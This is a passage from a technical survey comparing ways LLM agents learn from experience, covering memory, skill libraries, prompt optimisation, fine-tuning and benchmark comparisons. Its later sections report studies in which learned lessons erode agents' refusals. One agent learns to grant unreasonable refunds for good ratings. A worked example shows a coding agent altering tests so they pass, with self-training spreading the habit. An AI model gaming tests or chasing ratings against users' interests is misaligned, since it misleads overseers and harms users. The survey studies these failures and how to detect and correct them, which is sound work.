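Training on groups of related tasks mattered most. With random sequences, the ALFWorld score fell from 61.2% to 57.3%, presumably because skills from one task could then rarely be tested on the next. During training, the curator moved from mostly adding skills to revising existing ones.

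Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Player to Master*, used the same division of labour for games against an opponent with an exploitable habit. A trained model rewrites a memory of at most 512 tokens after each game, and a frozen model plays the next game with it. In six-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, the frozen player without memory won on average 0.43 more rounds than it lost. This margin was 0.21 with an untrained memory writer and 3.28 with the trained one. Cai and colleagues based the reward for each memory update only on the next game's result, because later results depend too much on chance, such as the cards dealt in poker.

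Putting lessons into the prompt while the agent trains can make it perform worse. When Wu and colleagues combined GRPO with each of two existing memory systems, the ALFWorld score fell from 76.4% to 52.0% and 54.5%. They blame lessons that fit the task in general but not the agent's current situation. MemHarness adds a step in which the agent compares its situation with the one a lesson came from, then keeps, rewrites or rejects the lesson before acting. GRPO trains this step along with the actions, and the score rose to 85.2%.

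### Training recovery rules into the weights: Agent-Reflex

*Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from pairs of failed and successful attempts, much as ExpeL does, then trains the agent's weights until it follows the rules without seeing them.

Dong and colleagues built 557 simulated tool services, each with its own database and 60 tasks that a program can check. They also logged 177,700 real tool responses, found 24,510 errors, and sorted these into eight kinds, which the simulated tools return at random. Nine models of different sizes attempted the tasks. An analysing model then compared successes with failures at the same task and wrote 1,170 rules, each linking a bad pattern to a corrective action.

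**Fine-tuning on recoveries.** The rules then help to produce three kinds of training example:

- The program returns the environment to the agent's first wrong turn, shows the agent the rule, and lets it continue.
- The agent starts the whole task again with the rule in its prompt.
- A simulated user objects after the wrong turn, and the agent continues from there.

Only continuations that complete the task go into the training set. The program deletes the rule from the stored text but keeps the user's objection, since a real user could say the same. The student therefore trains on examples of an agent recovering after an attempt has gone wrong. Re-ReST's repaired attempts don't show such recoveries, which the table of compounding errors suggests are very useful.

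In the last stage, the agent practises in a mixture of reliable and faulty environments, and GRPO-style reinforcement learning rewards success. The same model also rereads each of its attempts with the rule in its prompt. If a word it wrote would have been more likely with the rule, training makes that word more likely without it. This gives feedback on individual decisions, whereas the final reward scores only the whole attempt.

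All rows in the next table use Qwen3-8B. The overall score averages five tests of long tool use, and the noise score comes from tests with faulty tools and awkward users.

| Method | Overall | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.2 | 12.3 |
| Reflexion | 44.7 | 13.7 |
| ExpeL | 37.9 | not reported |
| NoisyAgent (practice with faulty tools) | 43.4 | 25.9 |
| EnvScaler (training in many environments) | 50.9 | 18.2 |
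| Agent-World (training in many environments) | 53.6 | not reported |
| Agent-Reflex | 58.6 | 29.1 |

Agent-Reflex's 18-point lead over the untrained model includes the benefit of practising in a large number of environments. Its 5-point lead over Agent-World, which also trains in many environments but without recovery rules, is a better measure of what the rules add. The noise results also suggest that the rules help, though NoisyAgent did slightly better on one half of that test.

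On noisy customer-service tasks, the full method scored 45.9. Removing the examples that continue from the first wrong turn, which give the agent practice at recovering from a specific mistake, lowered the score to 41.3, the largest drop from removing any part. Removing the rereading step lowered it to 43.7.

*ReflectPO* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning to reward recovery from errors and reports that its agents find and correct their own mistakes "to some extent".

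### What live training needs

GRPO compares rollouts that start from the same state, so the environment must return to that state repeatedly. Early Experience and Agent-Reflex require more because they return to a point in the middle of a task. A simulator can do this, but a live shop can't undo an order on demand. Zhang and colleagues point out that most real environments lack reliable simulators and standard ways to reset. Teams therefore build copies, as Dong and colleagues did, but the agent then learns the copy's errors too.

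Training on an agent's own attempts needs a reliable reward. ReasoningBank worked with an unreliable judge, but its lessons went into the prompt, where an agent can ignore a bad one. An agent can't ignore a change to its weights, so errors in the reward do more damage in training. An agent may also learn to earn the reward without doing the task, which is a safety problem as well as a waste of training.

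Training on the agent's own attempts takes many rollouts, because GRPO's rollouts go out of date as soon as the agent changes. A run with 100 updates, each using 16 tasks and eight rollouts per task, would need 12,800 attempts, or up to 256 million tokens at ALFWorld's maximum length. By comparison, GPT-4 took roughly 1,200 attempts to produce FireAct's 500 successes, which the team could reuse for every student model. SkillOS trained on 16 H100 processors for about three days on ALFWorld and five on WebShop.

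### Signs that live training is failing

The clearest sign that live training has harmed an agent is a lower score on held-out tasks than the model had before that training. PPO lowered the ALFWorld score of Song and colleagues' agent from 60.0 to 22.1, which would still look like progress if compared only with the untrained model's score of 0. Performance can also collapse suddenly, as it did with DPO in the Early Experience tests, so it helps to save the model often and test each saved version.

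It helps to count the groups in which all rollouts got the same reward. If most groups contain only failures, the agent needs easier tasks or more imitation first. If most contain only successes, the tasks are too easy to teach it anything more.

The total reward can rise while the agent gets no better at its task. SkillOS's reward weights valid edits as heavily as the executor's success, so the total would rise even if the curator only learned to write its commands correctly. Logging each part of the reward separately shows when this happens.

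A single training run is weak evidence. With Qwen3-8B as the executor, SkillOS led ReasoningBank by 5.5 points on ALFWorld, but its score had a standard deviation of 4.6 points between runs.

A test of whether training taught an agent to recover should include failures. On Agent-Reflex's customer-service tasks, faulty tools cut the trained agent's score from 62.1 to 38.4 and the untrained model's from 26.2 to 14.1, so the trained agent kept 62% of its score and the untrained model kept 54%. Most of the improvement was therefore in doing the task when the tools worked, and a smaller part was in coping when they didn't. A more direct test is to restore the environment to the point where earlier attempts had gone wrong and count how many the agent can still finish.

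## Comparing the methods on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Published scores for Reflexion on ALFWorld range from 43% to 97%. Shinn and colleagues solved 130 of 134 tasks with it. Zhao and colleagues reached 54% when they reran it for comparison with ExpeL. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) gives 42.7%, taken from the GiGPO paper by Feng and colleagues.

### Why the scores don't line up

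Some of the spread in results comes from the models used. The original paper used GPT-3, the rerun used gpt-3.5-turbo, and the 42.7% came from Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. The limits also differed, with the original allowing 12 attempts of up to 30 actions, the rerun four of up to 20, and Feng and colleagues up to 50 steps per attempt.

Some test programs also help the agent by listing the possible actions at each step, such as "go to table 1" or "open cabinet 4". Ferraz and colleagues say that Feng and colleagues' program does this. They also found, in their own early tests, that untrained models performed about 15% worse without the list.

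Baseline scores vary just as much. ReAct without retries scored 71% on ALFWorld with PaLM-540B, 40% with gpt-3.5-turbo and 17.1% with Qwen 2.5-7B. The same Qwen model scored 29.9% in tests by Ferraz and colleagues that used plain instructions and no worked examples. A 20-point improvement over ReAct can therefore start from very different baseline scores.

Even the ranking of the methods can change from one set of results to another. ETO beat plain fine-tuning on ALFWorld's unfamiliar tasks in Song and colleagues' own tests, but in the figures that Ferraz and colleagues collected for Qwen 2.5-7B, ETO scored 79.9% and plain fine-tuning 80.7%.

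Ferraz and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B with ordinary LoRA on successful attempts by a scripted expert, a hand-written program that comes with the simulator. The model scored 94.1%, compared with 85.1% for the best of the more elaborate training methods on their list and 89.6% for the expert. They warn that the comparison is only qualitative because the other figures come from other teams' set-ups.

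Longer training may explain part of this result. Teams often stop fine-tuning when the model's loss on held-out trajectories stops falling. In tests with Llama 3.1-8B, Ferraz and colleagues found that this loss was lowest within the first few passes through the data, but the agent's success rate often kept rising long afterwards, sometimes until near the 50th pass. A team that stops at the lowest loss may therefore publish a fine-tuning baseline that is too weak, which makes its own method look better.

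### The same models on easy and hard tasks

The usual ALFWorld test puts the agent in new rooms, but all six types of chore also appear in training. To test unfamiliar tasks, Ferraz and colleagues trained models on three "easy" types (putting an object somewhere, cleaning one, and examining one under a lamp) and left out three "hard" types (heating an object, cooling one, and putting two objects somewhere). In ScienceWorld, which simulates school science, the easy types include boiling and melting things, and the hard ones include genetics, growing fruit and testing electrical conductivity. The tests had 73 easy and 61 hard tasks in ALFWorld, and 85 easy and 64 hard tasks in ScienceWorld.

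They compared four agents built on the same model:

- Retrieval alone leaves the model unchanged. Before each task, the program finds the two stored attempts with the most similar task descriptions and puts them in the prompt. This resembles ExpeL's worked examples without its rules, except that the store also holds failed attempts, labelled as failures.
- Fine-tuning alone uses LoRA on the expert's successes at easy tasks, much as FireAct did with GPT-4's successes.
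- Fine-tuning with retrieval at test time gives that fine-tuned model two stored attempts in its prompt, which it never had during training.
- Fine-tuning with retrieval throughout puts retrieved attempts into the training prompts as well, so the model practises using them.

For the hard tests, the store held the scripted expert's attempts at hard types of task. Each cell gives the success rate on easy tasks, then the rate on hard tasks.

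| ALFWorld | Retrieval alone | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-tuning, retrieval at test time | Fine-tuning, retrieval throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 54.8 / 47.5 | 98.6 / 34.4 | 97.3 / 67.2 | 97.3 / 88.5 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 20.6 / 4.9 | 61.6 / 1.6 | 57.5 / 3.3 | 86.3 / 73.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 81.6 / 70.5 | 86.3 / 21.3 | 89.0 / 70.5 | 84.9 / 90.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M (long prompts) | 67.1 / 54.1 | 98.6 / 23.0 | 82.2 / 68.9 | 97.3 / 91.8 |

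Fine-tuned Ministral solved 72 of 73 easy tasks but only 21 of 61 hard ones, though the untrained model solved none of the hard tasks without retrieval. Some of the training evidently helped on the hard tasks, probably the command format and the steps that the chores share, since an agent must find and pick up an apple whether it is going to wash it or heat it. Qwen 2.5-7B gained nothing on the hard tasks, solving 23% before fine-tuning and 21% afterwards.

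On hard tasks, both Qwen models did far better with retrieval alone than with fine-tuning alone. Ministral scored 13 points higher with retrieval, but the difference could be noise (95% interval −5 to 31). Gemma failed nearly every hard task with either method.

Training with retrieved attempts made the biggest difference. It raised the hard-task scores of the three larger models by 20 to 23 points over adding the attempts only at test time. Gemma went from 3.3% to 73.8%, so it could hardly use the attempts until it had trained with them. Without that training, adding attempts can even lower a model's score. Qwen 2.5-7B-1M fell from 98.6% to 82.2% on easy tasks.

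The gains in ScienceWorld were smaller:

| ScienceWorld | Retrieval alone | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-tuning, retrieval at test time | Fine-tuning, retrieval throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 43.5 / 18.8 | 38.8 / 15.6 | 54.1 / 28.1 | 58.8 / 42.2 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 10.6 / 6.3 | 8.2 / 6.3 | 15.3 / 7.8 | 31.8 / 6.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 16.5 / 6.2 | 24.7 / 7.8 | 25.9 / 23.4 | 38.8 / 29.7 |
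| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M (long prompts) | 20.0 / 15.6 | 43.5 / 14.1 | 34.1 / 12.5 | 50.6 / 29.7 |

Using retrieval in both training and testing still beat fine-tuning alone on hard tasks by 16 to 27 points for every model except Gemma. But for Qwen 2.5-7B, its 6-point lead over adding retrieval only at test time is within the noise. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that ScienceWorld's hard tasks have less in common with its easy ones, and that similar-looking attempts are harder to tell apart in that benchmark.

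Reusing past attempts seems to help most when the next task needs nearly the same actions. On difficult mathematics problems, Dorovatas, Kalaj and Aljundi (2026), in *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories*, found negligible gains from putting a model's earlier reasoning into its prompt, even after the model had refined that reasoning. Training a few added vectors on one problem at a time, with the model's own majority answer as the reward, worked much better. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Experience Retrieval*, used GRPO to train a very small model to write advice for a larger, frozen one. On four mathematics benchmarks, this beat both retrieving stored experience and training the larger model directly with GRPO.

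### What the store has to contain

Ministral's 88.5% on hard ALFWorld tasks doesn't show that an agent can do an unfamiliar type of chore unaided. The store held 1,805 attempts at the same three types, 62% of them successful. Ferraz and colleagues therefore repeated the hard tests with Ministral and other stores, averaging three runs:

| What the store held (ALFWorld, hard tasks) | Retrieval alone | Fine-tuning, retrieval at test time | Fine-tuning, retrieval throughout |
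|---|---|---|---|
| 1,805 expert attempts at hard types | 44.3% | 68.3% | 91.8% |
| 1,799 attempts at hard types by Qwen2.5-70B | 44.3% | 65.6% | 90.2% |
| 15 expert attempts, five per hard type | 36.1% | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| 1,748 expert attempts at easy types | 8.7% | 29.5% | 41.5% |
| Nothing | 0.0% | 31.1% | 30.6% |
| The agent's own first attempts | 0.0% | 31.1% | 60.7% |

Fifteen relevant attempts helped far more than 1,748 attempts at other types of chore. The relevant attempts didn't have to come from a scripted expert, which few real tasks have. Examples from Qwen2.5-70B, a larger language model that succeeded in 69% of its stored attempts, worked about as well.

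When the store of examples was empty, training with retrieval did not help in ALFWorld and hurt performance in ScienceWorld, where the agent solved 3.1% of hard tasks, compared with 14.6% for the ordinary fine-tuned model. An agent trained to rely on examples therefore needs someone to first collect a handful of attempts at any new type of task.

The format of the examples can matter as much as their content. With four retrieved attempts, the untrained Qwen 2.5-7B scored 83.6% on the full ALFWorld test when the attempts were in JSON, a structured data format, and 1.5% when they were in plain text. Ministral lost only 16 points from the same change. Refreshing the examples at every step also lowered untrained Ministral's score on hard ALFWorld tasks, from 65.0% to 55.7% with four examples. ExpeL also did worse when its examples changed during an attempt.

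These tests help explain another of Ferraz and colleagues' cross-paper comparisons. With Qwen 2.5-7B, their simple retrieval agent scored 83.6% and Reflexion scored 42.7%. The retrieval agent could draw on thousands of expert attempts, whereas Reflexion learns only from the agent's own failures at the task. The gap reflects the quality of the experience at least as much as that of the method.

### Reusing the agent's own failures

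The last row of the table comes from a test closer to Reflexion, but without written notes. Ministral first attempted each hard task untrained and without retrieval, and failed all 61. Ferraz and colleagues stored these failed attempts, then let each agent try the same tasks with the attempts in the store. The agent trained with retrieval solved 60.7% of the tasks, twice its score with an empty store. The ordinary fine-tuned model did not benefit from the stored attempts.

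A failed attempt shows which commands had no effect and which cupboards were empty, so part of the gain may come from knowing the particular room, as in Reflexion's mug-and-lamp example. ExpeL's agents learned from failures by comparing them with successes. Here, failures were useful even without successes to compare them with, but only to a model that had practised reading past attempts.

The benefit depended on which attempts were in the store. When Ferraz and colleagues added the failed attempts to the 15 expert ones, the score fell from 83.6% to 70.5%. In ScienceWorld, adding them to the full expert store cut the score of the agent trained with retrieval from 47.9% to 29.7%. With only the failed attempts in the store, that agent scored 4.7%, little better than the 3.1% it scored with an empty store, and the ordinary fine-tuned model's score dropped from 14.6% to 6.2%.

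One likely cause is that the prompt has room for only two past attempts. The agent's own failure has the same task description as the new attempt, so it probably takes a place that would otherwise go to an expert's success. The ScienceWorld failures were also poor examples, since nearly half had earned the lowest possible score.

### Rewriting the prompt or training the model: GEPA

Ferraz and colleagues' comparison did not include reinforcement learning from fresh rollouts. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared GRPO with a method that also learns from fresh rollouts but changes only the agent's written instructions. GEPA works like this:

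1. It starts with a simple prompt and scores it on a set of validation tasks.
2. It picks a prompt from its pool to improve. Candidates are prompts that do best on at least one validation task, and a prompt that leads on more tasks has a better chance.
3. The agent attempts a small batch of training tasks with that prompt.
4. A language model reads the trajectories, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message, and revises the instructions.
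5. The agent repeats the batch with the revised prompt. If the average score rises, GEPA scores the new prompt on all the validation tasks and adds it to the pool.
6. When the budget of rollouts runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation tasks.

Unlike ExpeL, GEPA tests every revision before keeping it. It also keeps several good prompts and chooses which one to revise. On four tasks, this raised the average score by 12 points, compared with 6 points from always revising the best prompt so far.

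In the HotpotQA system, the model uses one prompt to write the second search query after the first search. The original prompt was a single sentence naming the inputs and the output. GEPA's version tells the model to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the first result gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

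Agrawal and colleagues ran both methods on Qwen3-8B. In HoVer, the model must find the evidence behind a claim. IFBench tests whether it follows precise instructions, and PUPA tests whether it can use an outside model without leaking private details. The last two tasks are in mathematics.

| Task | Before | GRPO, 24,000 rollouts | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
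| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of six tasks and scored 6 points higher on average. GRPO won on AIME, a competition with 30 problems, by about two problems.

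The paper's headline claim is that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts but kept searching until it had used 3,593. Counting all the rollouts each method used, GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer. Most of GEPA's rollouts went to scoring prompts on the validation tasks, so a smaller validation set might reduce the total further.

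The GRPO baseline looks weak. After 24,000 rollouts it had gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench, yet in other researchers' tests it greatly improved a 7B agent on ALFWorld. Agrawal and colleagues trained with LoRA but report similar results with full fine-tuning, so LoRA probably isn't the reason. GEPA also had more information, because the language model that revised its prompts was given text explaining why an attempt had failed, whereas GRPO used only a numerical score. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of changing text from the benefit of richer feedback.

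The GEPA study also provides little evidence about unfamiliar tasks, because the training and test tasks came from the same benchmarks. Unlike changes to a model's weights, though, GEPA's prompts can be reused with another model. Unchanged prompts written for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average from 53.0 to 62.0, compared with 65.2 when GEPA wrote prompts for GPT-4.1 mini directly.

### Replies from 2026

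GEPA needs fewer rollouts than reinforcement learning, but later work has found that it can still have too few. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) tested it with 250 calls, and in 15 of 21 runs GEPA returned the five-word starting prompt unchanged. With 1,000 calls, this happened in only 5% of runs, and the average score was 4.8 points higher.

*p1* (2026) found that GEPA hardly improved on the base model on mixed sets of reasoning problems. On IFBench, where the tasks are more alike, GEPA did about as well as a method that optimised prompts with reinforcement learning. This makes sense, since one set of instructions can cover similar tasks more easily than varied ones.

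Studies that use both methods can give them very different budgets. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), GEPA could make at most 1,000 scored calls, while a single reinforcement learning update used 1,024 rollouts in two of the three environments. Agrawal and colleagues also gave GRPO far more rollouts than GEPA, so their result doesn't settle which method is better at an equal budget.

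*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) discusses two more comparisons. In one, a simpler prompt search was competitive with GRPO, though GRPO did better on some tasks. In the other, reinforcement learning was better at finding loopholes in the reward than methods that don't change the weights. The paper attributes such mixed results to which behaviours a method can produce, how efficiently it finds them, and how much the feedback reveals. It adds that the choice of model and the way researchers count compute can affect the outcome.

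### How to run a fair test

A fair comparison of two ways to improve an agent takes more care than most of these papers show, but no step is technically difficult.

1. **Fix the set-up.** Use the same model, commands, action limit and worked examples for every method, and either list the valid actions for all of them or for none. If the methods need different prompt formats, try several for each.
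2. **Set aside whole types of task before collecting any experience.** New rooms or new questions of a familiar type test much less. For methods that retrieve examples, run the set-aside types twice, once with a few stored attempts at them and once with none.
3. **Give every method the same experience.** If one agent retrieves from 500 successful attempts, fine-tune the other on those 500. In Li and Li's mathematics experiments, for example, the retrieval methods started with memories built from the same training set.
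4. **Give every method the same budget for learning and tuning.** Count every rollout, including those that only score candidates. *P^2O* (2026) combines GRPO with GEPA and counts GEPA's rollouts as two extra per training task, so it compares six rollouts plus GEPA with eight rollouts of plain GRPO. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) tunes the prompts of all its methods with GEPA under one maximum budget, because hand-tuned prompts partly reflect how much effort went into each.
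5. **Allow equal tries at test time.** If one agent may retry, let the others retry with the same success signal, and include an agent that retries without notes or examples.
6. **Make the baselines strong.** Include the best simple prompt, retrieval of similar successes, and plain fine-tuning that runs long enough. Choose when to stop training by the agent's success on validation tasks, not by the loss, and never by its score on the test tasks.
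7. **Compare the methods task by task.** Count the tasks that only one of the two agents solved, and repeat the training as well as the test. With 61 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 6 points. If the two test sets are independent, each needs about 770 tasks before a 5-point lead stands clear of the margin of error. Running both agents on the same tasks usually reduces that number.

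## Inspecting and correcting what an agent has learned

A higher success rate doesn't show what an agent has learned or which parts should be removed. Zhao and colleagues list inspection first among ExpeL's strengths. Its rules and stored attempts are in plain language, so users can read and edit them, add their own and delete harmful ones, which is hard to do in a fine-tuned model. For Reflexion, Shinn and colleagues suggest that when an agent's use of a tool is too hard for people to follow, someone could check its reflections for bad intent before it uses the tool. But the agent writes a reflection only after a failure, so this check would cover its retries but not its first attempt. Neither team tested how well such oversight works.

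### Removing one bad lesson

Suppose that an agent has picked up the habit of guessing when it doesn't know the answer, as ExpeL's agent seems to have done on HotpotQA. In ExpeL the repair is short:

1. Read the 13 HotpotQA rules and delete or rewrite any that encourage guessing.
2. Search the stored successes for lucky guesses, since the agent may get one of them as a worked example.
3. Run the held-out tasks again, counting wrong answers separately from "unknown".

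The rule may return if the team extracts rules from the same pool again, because the attempts that suggested it are still there.

If a model fine-tuned with FireAct has the same habit, the repair takes longer:

1. Find the training trajectories that taught it. Nothing in the weights points back to them, so someone has to search the data and guess.
2. Remove them, or add trajectories in which the agent admits that it doesn't know.
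3. Fine-tune the original model again.
4. Repeat every test, because the new model may differ from the old one in other ways too.

LoRA offers a shortcut. Taking off the small added matrices brings the original model back at once, but every other lesson goes with them.

A team can also train the faulty model further. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tried this on a 7B model that had become less safe while training itself on coding problems it had generated. Safety training raised its share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before it trained itself.

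Text is therefore much easier to correct once somebody knows what is wrong with it, but finding the fault by reading is harder than the ExpeL and Reflexion papers suggest.

### Why reading the lessons is not enough

A reviewer can read an agent's lesson, but the agent may not follow it. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of 163 skills for research agents, points out that an agent can select the right skill and still leave out steps, change their order, ignore an instruction to stop or load only part of the reference material. In Reflexion's mug-and-lamp example, the note told the agent to find the lamp first, but the agent picked up the mug first and still succeeded.

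A lesson can also look harmless and still make the agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from ExpeL's, let agents collect lessons only from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful requests. When the prompt included workflows from a fixed set of past tasks, all seven models carried out more of the harmful requests on all three benchmarks, by 2 to 14 points.

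A repeat of the test used ReasoningBank, which adds lessons as the agent works. A control replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the share of harmful browser requests that the agent carried out, so lower is better.

| Model | No lessons | Lessons from harmless tasks | Longer instructions, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
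| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The control rules out prompt length as the cause. The team read cases in which the lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of those lessons described how to get something done, such as opening a container and putting an object in it, but not when to stop. A reviewer looking at any one of them would have no reason to delete it, yet GPT-4o acted unsafely more often when it had more of them in its prompt.

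Part of the increase comes from the agent becoming more competent. In 18% to 39% of the changed cases in the household tests, the lessons mainly fixed the format of the agent's output, which let it finish a task it had been failing. In those cases, the agent may have become more able to do harm without becoming more willing.

Shao and colleagues measured a larger drop. Their coding agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, initially refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. It then spent three rounds fixing the bugs in SWE-Bench Verified and summarised its strategies. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%. Adding a sentence telling the agent that the memories were for reference only, and that it must decide for itself, raised refusals to 66.9%.

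Storing examples of refusals is another partial remedy. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues added the agent's refusals of harmful requests to its memory, unsafe behaviour rose much less, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks. The only way to see such effects is to give the agent unsafe requests both with and without its memory.

### How a bad lesson spreads

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this "experience-following", and it happens with stored mistakes as well as good answers.

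The experiments covered three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one classifies attacks on a network. Each started with 100 to 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The table gives the success rate under four rules for what to store.

| What the agent added to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
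|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that passed a check against the reference | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents performed worse when they stored every attempt than when they learned nothing, and the third performed about the same. To confirm the cause, the team reran the driving tests after replacing the agent's own outputs in the retrieved examples with correct ones. Performance improved immediately. The gap between the original and corrected versions kept growing when the agent stored every attempt or relied on a model as judge.

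ReasoningBank coped better with an unreliable judge, probably because it stores advice, while these agents keep past answers as examples to imitate.

An agent can learn a wrong lesson from wrong feedback. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test requests after every tenth round. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The team found in the logs that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it connected refunds with good ratings. Ten requests are too few to determine exactly when the change happened, but written memory had the advantage that the team could find the event that caused it. In models that trained their own weights, safety fell gradually over 200 training steps, with no single event to remove.

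They also wrote 40 histories for agents in sales, service, medicine and finance, in which a certain kind of response had earned good feedback. In one, a medical agent that had done well by reassuring people told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the well-rated kind of response against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, none of them did. The team designed the histories to be tempting, so the 60% figure doesn't predict how often this would happen in ordinary use.

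### Deleting a rule after it has been used

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes why deleting a bad rule may not be enough. The rule shapes the agent's next attempts, which go into the store, and the agent later extracts new rules from them. The mistake can then reappear in a rule that nobody connects with the first. ExpeL avoids this loop if it extracts rules only once, after practice has finished, but the loop starts when a team repeats practice and extraction with the rules already in the prompt.

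The direct evidence that rules inherit faults from earlier rules is weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if the success rate of tasks that used it was at least 5 percentage points lower than that of tasks that didn't. In most of six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But a rule may look bad only because the agent retrieves it for hard tasks, and the paper doesn't report how many rules were in each group.

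Their experiment on whether to keep rules is more convincing. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. One version wrote guidance for each task from stored attempts and then threw it away, while the other stored the guidance for later use.

| Model and benchmark | Guidance thrown away | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
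| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Storing the guidance hurt the weaker model most. The team saw the same pattern when it reran ExpeL. On ALFWorld, ExpeL raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's score from 70.4% with ReAct to 88.0%, but lowered Llama-4-Scout's from 29.3% to 7.2%.

Guidance that is written for one task and then discarded is harder to oversee, because there is no list of rules for anyone to approve in advance. A team can log every piece and read a sample later, but by then the agent has already acted on it. Old mistakes in the stored attempts can also still carry over to later tasks.

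### Keeping the store small enough to review

ExpeL's lists had 13 to 20 rules, which a person can read in a few minutes. ReasoningBank can add three lessons per task and never deletes any, so the 684 WebArena tasks could produce about 2,000 lessons. In libraries with many contributors, outside contributions may also get less review. *Scientific Agent Skills* describes a collection in which 32 of the 163 skills don't list the maintainers as authors.

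Jiang and colleagues argue that people can't check skills by hand as fast as agents write them. They propose treating a new skill like new software and requiring it to pass tests on held-out tasks before it enters the library.

Regular deletion also helps. Xiong and colleagues removed records that the agent had rarely retrieved over a set period. For the hospital agent with reference checks, this cut the store from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering accuracy. Removing records that had led to poor results raised all three agents' scores by 1 to 4 points when results were judged against reference answers. When a language model judged the results instead, the same rule lowered two of the three scores, including the network agent's by almost 8 points. A weak judge is therefore more dangerous for deleting records than for adding them.

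*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unsafe skills that agents save in one session cause harm in a later one. The agents received a mixture of ordinary and harmful requests and could save skills, then started a new session in which only the skills remained and every request was ordinary. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved an unsafe skill, 19 retrieved one in the new session, and 15 went on to cause harm. Replacing the harmful requests in the first session with ordinary ones reduced average harm in the new session from 13.1% of tasks to 1.5%.

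They then compared ways of policing the library on one agent, averaging two learning methods:

| Treatment of saved skills | New tasks with harm | New tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Keep or drop skills by usefulness alone | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| Check for safety when saving and when retrieving | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| The same, and test edited skills on ordinary tasks | 5.3% | 52.0% |

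In the safety check, one model marks risky passages and another may delete or narrow them but never add text. Skills that are later associated with harm drop out of use. The check worked, but it also removed steps that ordinary tasks needed. Testing the edited skills first recovered nearly all of that loss, and the extra harm was two tasks out of 150. Judging skills by usefulness alone removed more than half of the harm and made the agent much better at its job. That makes it a sensible minimum even for a team with no safety budget.

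Anyone who can write to an agent's memory can plant bad lessons in it, so write access needs as much protection as the agent's code.

### Faults that training puts into the weights

Fine-tuning on a teacher's successes makes every recorded action more likely, whether or not it contributed to the success. By the formula from the FireAct discussion, an outcome filter multiplies an action's frequency by $s(a)/\bar s$, its success rate relative to the teacher's average. If a bad habit has no effect on success, the ratio is 1 and the student learns the habit at the teacher's frequency. If the habit causes failures to be scored as successes, the ratio is above 1 and the habit becomes more common.

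Suppose a coding agent alters the tests in 5% of its attempts so that they always pass, and solves 40% of the rest honestly. Out of 100 attempts, 5 pass because of altered tests and 38 pass honestly, so altered tests account for 5 of the 43 successes, or about 12%. A student model that copies those successes perfectly will alter the tests more than twice as often as its teacher.

If the agent trains repeatedly on its own successes, the share keeps growing:

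| Rounds of training | Attempts that alter the tests | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 43% |
| 1 | 12% | 47% |
| 2 | 25% | 55% |
| 3 | 45% | 67% |
| 4 | 67% | 80% |
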